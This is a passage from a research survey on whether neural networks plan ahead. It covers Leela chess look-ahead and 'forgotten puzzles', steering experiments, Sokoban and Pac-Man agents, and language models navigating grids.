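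Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments on 23,601 solved puzzles, using the original network and the real game histories. Their probe reached 90% accuracy, and their patching and ablation results were similar to the earlier ones, so the fine-tuning did not create the effect.

### What happens without a sacrifice?

All of these effects are weaker in the 17% of puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares. In those puzzles, zeroing L12H12's entry between the third and first moves' squares does less damage than zeroing its other 4,095 entries. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the parts they found may specialize in sacrifices.

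Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined this difference by labeling each puzzle with the target squares of its moves, numbered in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle's label is 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another.

| Label | Typical case | Effect of patching the third move's square |
| --- | --- | --- |
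| 112 | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player continues elsewhere | strong |
| 123 | all three moves land on different squares | moderate |
| 122 | the player captures the piece that just replied | weak |

L12H12 mattered most in the 112 puzzles. In the 122 and 123 puzzles, no single head had a strong effect when patched. The network may spread the computation over many heads in those puzzles, or rely less on look-ahead.

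Longer puzzles show the same pattern at later moves. The fifth move's square matters a lot if the opponent's fourth move captures the piece that made the third, but hardly matters if the fifth move captures the piece that made the fourth. L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square, in some puzzles directly to the first move's square. Cruz concludes that the network applies similar mechanisms to the third, fifth and seventh moves. A few types of puzzle don't fit the pattern, but its regularity makes it less likely that the network has learned a separate rule for each number of moves.

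Other attention heads also contribute to look-ahead. L12H12 is more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, and L12H17, in the same layer, is more important in puzzles that don't.

### How far ahead?

Cruz reports that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence is much weaker for the seventh move than for the fifth. In a set of 2,200 seven-move puzzles, patching the seventh move's square usually had a small effect. In the type of puzzle that Cruz probed, the probe for that square did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. The limit seems to be about seven moves, or the player's fourth turn, since both sides' moves are counted.

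The probes could also find the opponent's moves, even though patching the squares of those moves had little direct effect. The network therefore contains this information and may use it in a way that patching one square doesn't reveal.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well BT4, a newer Leela network, does without the search program in positions where the player can force checkmate.

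| Player's turns until mate | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 97.0% |
| 3 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 77.6% |
| 5 | 70.7% |

A mate in five takes nine moves, counting both sides, which is more than the seven that Cruz found in the older network. BT4 may look further ahead, but it could also find many of the first moves without representing the final mate, because an attack that leads to mate in five often looks strong well before the end.

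### Two lines in the same position

To test whether Leela also considers alternatives to the principal variation, Cruz looked for positions with two plausible first moves, each followed by a clear continuation. The network had to give both first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the reply and third move in each line at least 70%. The two lines had to use different squares, and the principal variation could not end in checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

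Cruz then patched in square activations from altered positions that made both first moves worse. Patching the square of line B's third move often made Leela more likely to choose line A, and patching the square of line A's third move often made it more likely to choose line B. Attention head L12H12 seemed to pass information from the third move to the first within each line, and little between the lines.

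The rise in the other move's probability is partly arithmetic, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose A and B each have 0.45 and all other moves together have 0.1. If a patch reduces B's odds relative to every other move by 40%, B falls to 0.33 and A rises to 0.55, although nothing about A has changed. The experiment does show that each move's score depends on its own continuation, so the network uses information about two possible futures in the same forward pass.

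Cruz's samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each reported group. Leela also noticeably preferred one move in half to two thirds of the puzzles, which may have reduced the effects. In handmade positions with two different mates in two, L12H12 also made connections across lines, linking the third move's square in one line with the first move's square in the other.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

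Lin and colleagues studied the same question without choosing particular squares or heads in advance. They used BT4, which also has 15 layers but is larger, with 191 million parameters according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). They trained a simplified substitute for each attention block and each feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes squares separately. Each substitute has 16,384 features, but only 30 are active on any one square. Many features have a clear meaning, such as "an opponent's knight is here" or "a bishop can reach this square".

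To find which features support a move, the researchers removed each active feature's contribution in turn and measured the change in the move's probability. They kept the most influential features and linked two whenever removing the earlier one changed the later one. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

They also traced the knight puzzle this way. The pathway for the move to g6 includes a feature for the black pawn's control of that square and a group of features for a rook attack from h4. A feature in layer 14 passes the information from h4 to g6. This is only one position, but they used a different method on a different Leela network and found the same flow of information that Jenner and colleagues had described.

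The researchers compared the pathways for the network's top two moves in many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number that appeared in both sets by the number that appeared in at least one. This overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features per 100. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap averaged 1.63%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

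Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves. The network clearly computes the scores of different moves largely separately. But they acknowledge that its design encourages this, because each score depends on only two squares in the final step. Two moves could also have separate pathways if the network scored both using only the current board. The overlap figures are therefore little evidence about look-ahead unless we also know what the features represent, as we do in the knight puzzle.

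### A missed mate in one

Another of Lin and colleagues' cases suggests a limit to what BT4 computes. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture on g7.

The pathway for the queen move includes features that carry information about the support of White's bishop to h7, and another that marks squares defended by Black's rook. When the researchers copied the "defended by the rook" feature onto h7, which the rook doesn't defend, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%. That probability therefore depends on whether Black could recapture on the next move.

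But White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, also had a large effect. Without the pawn, the network gave the mating move 91.7%. Removing only the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network gives too much weight to defence in this position.

BT4 solves nearly all mates in one, but it occasionally misses one, which a program that tried every legal move and checked for mate would not do. These failures show that the network's final choice depends on other factors besides the consequences of each move. Sandmann and colleagues found something similar in the older network, which can rank a winning move first in its middle layers but rank another move above it by the final layer.

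### Does Leela search?

Cruz's results suggest that the network does a modest form of search, if comparing several lines of play counts as search. In some positions, it represents how play would continue after each of two first moves. Each continuation affects the score of its own first move, and the network's output selects a move based on these scores.

A chess search normally does more, because it has to allow for the opponent's choices. In its simplest form, it values a move as

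value(move) = min over replies of [max over follow-ups of value(resulting position)]

A move's value depends on the opponent's best reply, but none of these studies tested whether Leela compares possible replies when it evaluates a move. The puzzles make this hard to test because the researchers deliberately chose positions where the opponent has one obvious reply.

Cruz found ten puzzles where the player has two ways to give mate on the third move. In the clearest one, attention head L12H12 carried support for the first move from both mating squares. A search that scores each move by its best continuation would not rate the first move higher because of a second mate. Adding up the support looks more like a rule of thumb that favours moves with many promising continuations, but one puzzle is far too little to settle this.

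Cruz also says that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network trained on thousands of knight sacrifices followed by rook mates might store the whole combination as one pattern, with its parts on g6 and h4. It would still count as looking ahead, but it wouldn't need to work out the line each time. L12H12 responds to similar patterns at different points in a line, which is evidence against a separate memory for each combination but doesn't show that the network calculates each line step by step.

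One could test for search with positions where a sacrifice wins against the natural reply but fails against a less obvious one. If Leela compares replies, its activations on the square of the less obvious reply should lower the probability it gives the sacrifice. Patching in activations for that square from a version of the position where the less obvious reply no longer works should then make Leela more likely to play the sacrifice.

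## Why does Leela discard winning moves that it has found?

Leela's network sometimes gives a winning move the highest probability at an earlier layer but not in its final output, so it plays a different move. Sandmann and colleagues, who first described this in 2025 and revised their paper in November 2026, call such positions forgotten puzzles. If look-ahead found the winning move, the network computed how to win but did not use the result, which would be odd for a system that selects its moves by whether they win.

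### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used the logit lens to find out which move ranks highest at each layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method for language models in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies a network's output layers to the activations from an earlier layer instead of the last one. This can work because each layer of a transformer adds its output to the existing activations, so their format tends to stay the same from layer to layer.

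Leela's network needed a modified lens because it also rescales the activations after every addition. Each attention step and each feed-forward step updates a square's activations h by

h_new = norm(k × h + f(h))

where f(h) is the contribution of that step, k is a constant of about 2.34, and norm does the rescaling. To read layer 8, for example, the researchers ran the network normally up to that layer, then set f(h) to zero in all later steps but kept the rescaling. The output layers then computed move probabilities from all 64 squares as usual. The 15 layers have the numbers 0 to 14, so the reading after layer 14 is simply the network's output.

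The researchers let these readings play chess against one another. The reading after layer 0 reached a rating of 609, layer 5 reached 993, layer 10 reached 1082, layer 13 reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268. The later layers reorder the moves as well as raising the network's confidence in those it already favoured. Until late in the network, a layer's ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking.

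Readings from early layers still need caution. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) concluded that the logit lens is hard to trust in the early layers of language models, where its top predictions are mostly uncommon words, probably because most words are uncommon. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) proposed training a small correction for each layer. But this correction is trained to match the final output, and Barez and colleagues note that the corrected readings may come to resemble that output. Sandmann and colleagues didn't use a corrected lens because it could hide the disagreements that define forgotten puzzles.

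### A mate in two that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, Black's queen can capture on f1 with check, forcing mate on the next move. The probabilities of this move and the three moves that end up more probable are as follows.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Queen takes on f1 | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
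| Queen to d7 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| Rook to d7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.9% | 13.3% |

The right move already has the highest probability after layer 0, but the network can hardly have found the mate by then. The four possible queen captures share 98% of the probability at that point, so the layer seems to favour captures in general. The right move's rise to 88.3% in layer 12 is more interesting, because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Two layers later, the most probable move is a queen retreat to c8, which loses.

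To study many such cases, the researchers filtered the Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network also gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The network can therefore continue the winning line in these puzzles after the first move has been played.

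The filter makes forgetting look more common than it is, because it selects puzzles that are hard to solve without look-ahead. The network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, and the paper's figures imply that it forgets the winning move in about 450 of them.

### Is look-ahead still working?

The simplest explanation would be that look-ahead fails in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by repeating the earlier patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Leela no longer ranks the right move first but still gives it some probability, so they could measure how much each intervention reduced that probability.

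The results were similar to those for solved puzzles. Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Zeroing the same attention entry in L12H12 lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, and in 61.6% of them it had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In the mate in two, removing this entry cut the right move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles, since probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten ones.

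These experiments show that look-ahead is active, but not that it caused the right move to lead in an earlier layer. The revised paper tests this more strictly. It counts look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square does more damage than 95% of patches to random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the puzzles tested. In 2,068 puzzles that met this condition, the right move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 entry removed the move from the top in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all the head's other entries were cut instead. Cutting both the L12H12 entry and the corresponding entry of a head in layer 13 removed it in 44.4%.

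The researchers call these figures lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but it remains unclear whether look-ahead was necessary in more than half of these puzzles. The claim that the network computes the winning line and then discards it is well supported for many forgotten puzzles, but not for all 8,648.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ranked first after the attention step of the last layer. Only the last feed-forward step remains, so the move must lose first place there.

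### From attack to safety

The winning moves in forgotten puzzles are mostly aggressive. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the correct move gives check in 76.9%. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the late layers bias the network toward safe moves.

They measured such preferences with the evaluation rules of Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016 whose programmers wrote separate formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much it changes a feature c, and averaged the changes using a layer's move probabilities:

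preference for c = sum over moves of [probability of m × change in c after m]

Suppose a layer gives a probability of 0.7 to a move that lowers the safety of the player's king by 20 points and 0.3 to a move that raises it by 10. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the readings shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

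This shift isn't a defect in itself. It happens in the layers where the network's playing strength rises most steeply. Most attacks that look tempting in a real game don't work, so a general preference for safety usually improves the choice of move, though it occasionally ruins it. Sandmann and colleagues similarly call the preference a sensible generalization from the training games.

### Steering against safety

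To test whether the preference causes the forgetting, the researchers weakened it. For each feature, they computed the direction in a layer's activations that most increases the final output's preference for that feature, averaged over ordinary positions. They then changed the activations on every square by

h′ = h + α × L × v

where v is that direction with length 1, L is the average length of the activations in that layer, and α sets the strength. A negative α reduces the preference.

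The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, weakened the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers selected it on the general puzzle set, and it recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, excluding the 53 that were in both sets.

With the same edit, the network solved 519 more puzzles in the general set but failed 129 that it had solved before. When the researchers chose the edit's strength on one half of the puzzles and tested it on the other, the solve rate averaged 92.4%, up from 88.6%. Edits along random directions helped much less.

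Sandmann and colleagues conclude that learned preferences for safety are a primary cause of forgotten puzzles. The steering results support this less directly than one might think from the 71.7% figure. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so a more aggressive network should solve more puzzles, even ones that no layer had solved before. The edit did solve 34.4% of such puzzles in the general set. It was also large, at half the average length of the activations. The researchers report its effect on puzzles but not on whole games, where a network that gives less weight to threats might well play worse.

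They did check whether steering merely makes the network prefer captures, checks and sacrifices. Features that distinguish these kinds of moves well tended to work better for steering, but the correlation was moderate (0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles). Three of the four safety-related features worked clearly better than expected from this correlation, and the fourth, the safety of the player's own king, worked only slightly better.

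Steering much earlier, at layer 2, gives stronger evidence that something suppresses the right move. It recovered 240 of the forgotten puzzles in the general set. In those puzzles, the probability of the right move hardly changed in the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer. The steering therefore seems to have weakened the suppression at the end without helping the network find the move.

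### How might the suppression work?

Sandmann and colleagues say they can't explain precisely how the network implements its preference for safety. Their Stockfish features are stand-ins for whatever the network represents and describe only the position one move ahead. They also ran the causal experiments on only one network.

Lin and colleagues traced something similar in more detail in BT4, the newer Leela network that ranked a mate in one as its second choice because of an irrelevant pawn on g2. Removing the feature that detects the pawn weakened another feature by 37%. The weakened feature relates to queen exchanges and is usually active when the queen is protected. The researchers suggest that the network then treated its queen as unprotected and became more likely to move it, which happens to give mate.

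But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mating move by only 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing the pawn feature had raised it by more than 60. Most of the pawn feature's effect must therefore reach the output in some other way. The researchers also found a feature for possible rook and queen checks whose activity moved from g2 to g7 when they removed the pawn feature. Copying its activity to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of the rival pawn move by about 3 points, again a small part of the total effect. This is a useful lead, but it concerns one position in a different network.

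### Did training ask for the wrong move?

The network learned to imitate a tree search and was not trained on puzzles. If that search tends to avoid sacrifices in these positions, the network's choice would be an accurate imitation rather than a mistake.

Sandmann and colleagues checked this by running the search on every puzzle with the settings used to generate the training data. In the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search's visits went to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of these puzzles. Training on these positions would therefore have pushed the network towards the solution.

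When the search puts all its visits on one move, the training loss is −ln(p), where p is the network's probability for that move. In the mate in two, this loss would be 0.12 for the reading after layer 12 and 2.85 for the final output. The reading after layer 13 matched the search better than the final output did in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of the solved ones.

The researchers think that these exact positions most likely never occurred in training. The network seems to have learned a preference that lowers its average loss and applied it in positions where it leads to the wrong move. Leela's training signal would have favoured the right move if these positions had come up. This makes its failure to generalize different from that of the maze agent, whose training levels did not distinguish the cheese from the corner well enough.

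Leela's normal search corrects most of these mistakes. Leela plays the right move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when it can search 8 positions, and in 99.1% when it can search 2,048.

### The network's own estimate of winning

In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the policy's top move. In the mate in two, it gives a 99.8% chance of winning after the queen takes on f1 and at most 0.3% after any other move. A simple program that ran the network on each resulting position and chose the move with the highest estimate would find the mate.

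The two outputs are for different positions, so they don't show that the network knows which move wins and plays another. In the puzzle position itself, the value output doesn't indicate a win either. In the mate in two, it gives Black a 1.4% chance. Across all the forgotten puzzles, the average estimate is 21.6% before the right move and 75.6% after it.

The low estimate makes sense if the value output predicts how the game will go when the network's own policy chooses the move. For a policy π, the value of a position s should be

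V(s) = sum over moves of [π(m) × V(position after m)]

with the values on both sides calculated for the same player. In the forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the right move 16.9% on average, and the chance of winning after it is about 75.7%. This contributes 0.169 × 0.757, or 12.8 percentage points. The other moves contribute about 10 more, for a total of 23.0%, which is close to the 21.6% that the value output gives directly. The two outputs therefore agree with each other, and both largely miss the win until someone plays the first move.

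The policy can't choose moves by comparing the value output's ratings of the resulting positions, because the network computes both outputs side by side from a single position. The result therefore doesn't establish a conflict between knowledge and action. The policy might still compare moves by some internal estimate of how likely each line is to win, with a preference for safety distorting that estimate, but nobody has found such an estimate for individual lines. The known parts of the network fit equally well with a policy that adds up many considerations, including winning continuations and king safety.

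Forgotten puzzles also partly test whether the network chooses moves by their outcome or by the usual signs of a good move, since the two point to different moves in these puzzles. The network follows the signs in forgotten puzzles, but in many of the solved puzzles it chooses the winning move even though that means giving up material. An agent that always chose by the outcome it had computed would not be so inconsistent, though one that sometimes distrusted its own calculations might be.

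### An experiment that changes the aim of the game

Every game in Leela's training had the same goal, and none of these experiments varied it. Steering against safety changes how the network plays for a win, and patching a future move changes which lines it rates highly. Neither result shows whether the network stores the goal of checkmate separately from the methods for reaching it. As with the Sokoban agent, the goal could be built into the same weights that find the moves.

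Testing this would require a network that has learned to pursue different outcomes on the same board. Researchers could train one on a version of chess in which a player wins by bringing the king to a marked square. The marked square would change from game to game, and only 48 of the 64 squares would be marked during training. Researchers could then look for activations that represent the marked square and overwrite them with the pattern for one of the 16 squares never marked in training.

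If the network has an explicit outcome target, it should then play sensibly for the new square from many positions, without the researchers supplying any moves. It should give up pieces only when this clears a path for the king. The parts of the network that represent how a rook or a knight moves should work as before, but the network's ranking of the resulting lines should change. The test should use squares left out of training, because a network that had only learned separate habits for each familiar square could also respond to a switch between them.

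Because the mark would have to appear in the input, an edit might only change what the network perceives. To check that it does more than that, researchers would also need two different cues for the mark, as in the experiment proposed for the maze agent. They can't run this test on the existing Leela network, because it has never had to represent more than one aim.

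## Do the findings hold in other networks and games?

Most experiments described so far examined one trained network per game. Taufeeque and colleagues checked parts of their account on networks from four other Sokoban training runs, but these all had the same architecture. Bush and colleagues looked for planning in three Sokoban agents with different architectures and in an agent that plays another game.

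### Does planning need several ticks?

The original Sokoban agent makes three passes through three layers before each move. Bush and colleagues trained one agent that makes nine passes through a single layer, and another that makes a single pass through nine layers. All three designs make nine layer updates per move, so detailed information can travel equally far across the board.

After 100 million training steps, the one-layer agent solved 84.9% of new levels and the nine-layer agent solved 94.2%. Five thinking steps at the start of a level let the nine-layer agent solve an extra 5.3% of medium levels and the one-layer agent an extra 0.8%, a gain too small to mean much. But in both agents, probes on the network's memory decoded future box pushes and agent movements far better than probes on the raw board, and the decoded routes became more accurate during the thinking steps.

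Editing the routes changed what both agents did, although the nine-layer agent needed edits four times as strong. In that agent, probes read the box routes well in layers 6 to 8 and the agent's own path in layers 8 and 9. Edits to box routes worked much better in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was slightly more accurate in layer 8, so the layer with the most accurate probe may not be the best one to edit. The researchers suggest that the network changes its plan for the boxes in layer 6 and that later layers use the plan to work out where the agent should walk. That would fit the evidence from the original agent, whose own path mostly follows from its box routes.

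The nine-layer agent is an ordinary recurrent network that runs one tick of computation per move, so learned planning in Sokoban doesn't depend on repeated ticks. However, this agent takes more moves to settle on a plan.

### A network without memory

Bush and colleagues trained a residual network (ResNet) with 24 blocks of two convolutional layers each. This is a harder case because the network can't carry anything over from one move to the next, so it has to compute any plan from the current board in a single pass.

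Probes for box pushes improved until about the 10th block, and probes for the agent's path until about the 16th, after which both declined. This suggests that the network works out the box routes before the agent's path. The researchers also drew the decoded box routes at the first step of four levels. In two of these, the network had a complete plan by the 10th block. In one of the two, it initially sent both boxes on the left to the same target. The upper box could not reach any other target, and in later blocks the plan sent the lower box to one further away.

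The editing results are harder to interpret. Edits worked very well in the first block, although probes were less accurate there than in later blocks. The researchers suggest that the network forms a first plan in that block and then refines it. But if its convolutions cover 3×3 patches, as in the other agents, an activation in the first block can depend only on squares up to two steps away, so it can hardly represent a route across the board. The edits, which were again four times the usual strength, may instead have changed what the later blocks detect on the board. For example, they could have made a path look blocked, and the network could then have planned around it. The best evidence for planning in the ResNet is therefore the gradual improvement of the routes, which comes from probes and a handful of drawn examples.

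### Pac-Man

In Mini PacMan, the agent moves through a maze, eats food and avoids ghosts that chase it. Eating a pill makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, during which the agent can eat them. Food earns 1 point, a pill 2 and a ghost 5. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) agent on 13×13 mazes for 250 million steps.

The probe for the agent's path that had worked in Sokoban found little here. After some experimentation, the researchers had more success with a narrower probe for the squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. A single square's activations were enough to predict these visits, but predicting the direction of movement as well required the surrounding 3×3 patch. The decoded squares tended to form connected paths, which often led to a pill or, while the ghosts were edible, to a ghost. Large parts of these paths changed as play went on.

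This is much weaker evidence than the Sokoban results. The researchers tried more than one concept before finding one that worked, the scores were fairly low, and they did not edit the paths to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. They think their concepts only correlate with what the agent actually uses to plan.

Mini PacMan is still a promising place to look for an explicit representation of the outcome an agent is pursuing, because the agent has reason to pursue different things at different times, whereas in Sokoban the boxes always belong on targets. If the network represents a particular ghost or pill as its target, separately from the path to it, a researcher could try to swap one target for the other. However, the game's grid layout suits the DRC architecture, so even a clear result would leave open whether less specialised networks learn to plan in less orderly environments.

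### Would other researchers find the same things?

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, asked AI systems to investigate planning in a trained Sokoban agent without showing them the earlier results. In their system, Station, six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and read one another's papers. They received the game, a trained network and the question of whether the network forms internal plans, but had no internet access. The three runs averaged about 44 hours of experiment time each.

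The researchers had divided the main findings of Bush and colleagues into 11 items. On average, Station's reports contained 8.33 of them, or 75.8%.

| Type of finding | Items | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probes that decode future movements | 4 | 99.1% |
| How plans form and change | 4 | 63.9% |
| Effects of editing plans | 3 | 60.5% |

Station's agents didn't discover that routes grow from both boxes and targets. One of the original study's authors rated 24 of their research proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5 for interest. Other AI research systems recovered far fewer of the items, between 6.1% and 19.2%.

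This has some value as a replication because agents working without the paper arrived at similar probes and often steered the network. But they studied a trained network from the original set-up, so the result doesn't show whether the findings hold in other architectures or games. Some items, such as testing edits on levels with a short and a long route, describe the original method rather than the network, so the 75.8% partly measures how closely Station's approach resembled the earlier one. Chung also co-wrote the earlier study, published in April 2025, and some of the AI models have training data from after that date. Du and Chung acknowledge that the models may have seen the findings, but point out that the models did not recover most of the findings when asked directly.

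### Language models in a grid

A language model that plays a grid game gets its destination from its instructions, whereas these agents learned one fixed task by reward. The model must therefore be able to head for different places, and anyone can redirect it by editing the text. Finding the goal's position in its activations proves little by itself, because the position is already in the input.

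*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, on grids from 7×7 to 15×15. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid did not significantly affect accuracy.

An object that looked like a goal could distract the model. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. This resembles the maze agent's attraction to the corner.

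To decode the model's map of the grid, the researchers trained a small neural network, or probe, on activations from just before the model started its written reasoning. Given a square's coordinates, the probe predicted what was there. It was right about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11×11 grids, where a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The decoded map was imprecise, but the top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps off. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

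The researchers then calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among the best on the decoded map, and 86.9% were among the best on the real grid. Of its mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct moves on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

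That is possible, but the real grid predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. The 57.9% also needs to be compared with what chance would produce. In a grid with few walls, two of the four moves are often equally good, so a mistaken move has a fair chance of being correct on a slightly wrong map. The figure was highest (88.4%) on grids with few walls and lowest (37.4%) on the most maze-like ones. Allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal improved the match but also made the test easier to pass.

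Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from before the reasoning, it got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. With activations from after the reasoning, its accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but its accuracy on longer sequences fell. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes to a goal often repeat the same move. The activations thus contain some information about moves beyond the next one.

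The evidence that the model uses the map is weak. The researchers patched in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had decoded the map had no effect. The model's choice changed only when they patched every layer at once, either at the tokens that depict the grid or at the last token before the move. Patching every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. In the maze network, by contrast, changing a single activation was often enough to redirect the agent.

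### Values that don't decide the move

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked whether language models rank their possible moves correctly even when they choose badly. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 on a 5×5 grid and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the grid, the model saw only neighbouring squares but received a record of everything it had seen.

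In the grid, they defined the value of a move a from situation s as

V(s, a) = −(steps from the new square to the goal)

counting squares the model had not yet seen as free. A linear probe predicted the values of the four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, the value of clicking on a product was the average final reward over 40 simulated continuations, and the probe only had to say which of two products was better.

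| Environment and model | Both right | Only the probe right | Only the model right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In the grid, the probe was right in at least about 98% of situations, while the smallest model chose correctly in only 41%. However, the researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may have computed the ranking itself from the model's record of the map. The probe still did well where a wall forced a detour and straight-line reasoning would fail, which partly answers this objection. Even so, it may be safer to say only that the activations contain the information needed to rank the moves.

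Steering gave a similar picture. Changing the activations along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect on the model's choices. The researchers therefore looked at how activations change when values change naturally. In the grid, they compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one square was blocked, and fitted a matrix B that converts a change in the decoded distances, Δv, into the accompanying change in activations:

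Δh ≈ B × Δv

To steer the model, they chose a change in the distances that favoured the probe's preferred move, multiplied it by B and added the result to the activations. This worked more reliably, especially in later layers. On 100 test maps, it raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for the smallest model, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for the largest. In WebShop, the largest model's average reward rose from 0.358 to 0.452.

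Some of the improvement in the grid may have come from the researchers replacing moves into known obstacles or off the board with the probe's best valid move. The probe also chose which move to favour, so the gains don't show that the model normally compares moves by value. The mismatch is similar to the one in Leela's forgotten puzzles, but interventions on Leela showed that the network used the look-ahead information. Luo and colleagues have not shown that their model uses the values they decoded.

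### Steering towards a route

In the maze experiments, researchers specified a place and the network found its own way there, at least for some places. Later work on steering has controlled behaviour more strongly, but not by editing a target.

In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network to walk from a start square to a goal square by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer one route without changing its weights. Methods that, like the cheese vector, use the difference in activations between two kinds of run hardly changed its choice of route.

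The network has no memory, so on the square where the routes split, its activations h are the same whichever route the agent is about to take, and the difference between the two cases is h − h = 0. The activations differ only after the agent has chosen, when the choice can no longer be changed.

The researchers instead calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the probability of each move the agent made. They weighted these changes by how well the run turned out under the new preference and averaged them:

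v = average of [(G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

Here π(a | o) is the probability of move a given observation o, ∇ₕ is the direction in the activations that raises this probability fastest, G is the reward that follows under the new preference, and b is a typical reward for comparison. Adding a suitably scaled v to the activations makes moves that led to the preferred route more likely.

Without steering, the agent took the upper route with 43% probability. Steering it toward that route raised the probability to 82%, and steering it toward the lower route raised that route's probability from 57% to 83%. The average path grew only from 4.36 to about 4.5 steps, so the agent still reached the goal efficiently. Using only one example run per route produced nearly the same effect.

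This vector influences the agent's movements. The researchers built it from the moves, and the goal square stayed in place. The experiment doesn't test whether the network stores the goal's location, or whether someone could change that stored location.

Poupart and colleagues also steered Maia, a chess network trained to predict human moves, towards the solutions of puzzles involving forks, pins and skewers. They used one vector for each type of puzzle, derived from 40 examples. Each vector alone made the correct move about 1.5 times as likely in new puzzles of its type, and all three together made it about 2.2 times as likely. The vectors therefore overlap, perhaps because each one also makes tactical moves in general more likely, so it is hard to see them as three separate aims.

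### Steering robots towards a chosen object

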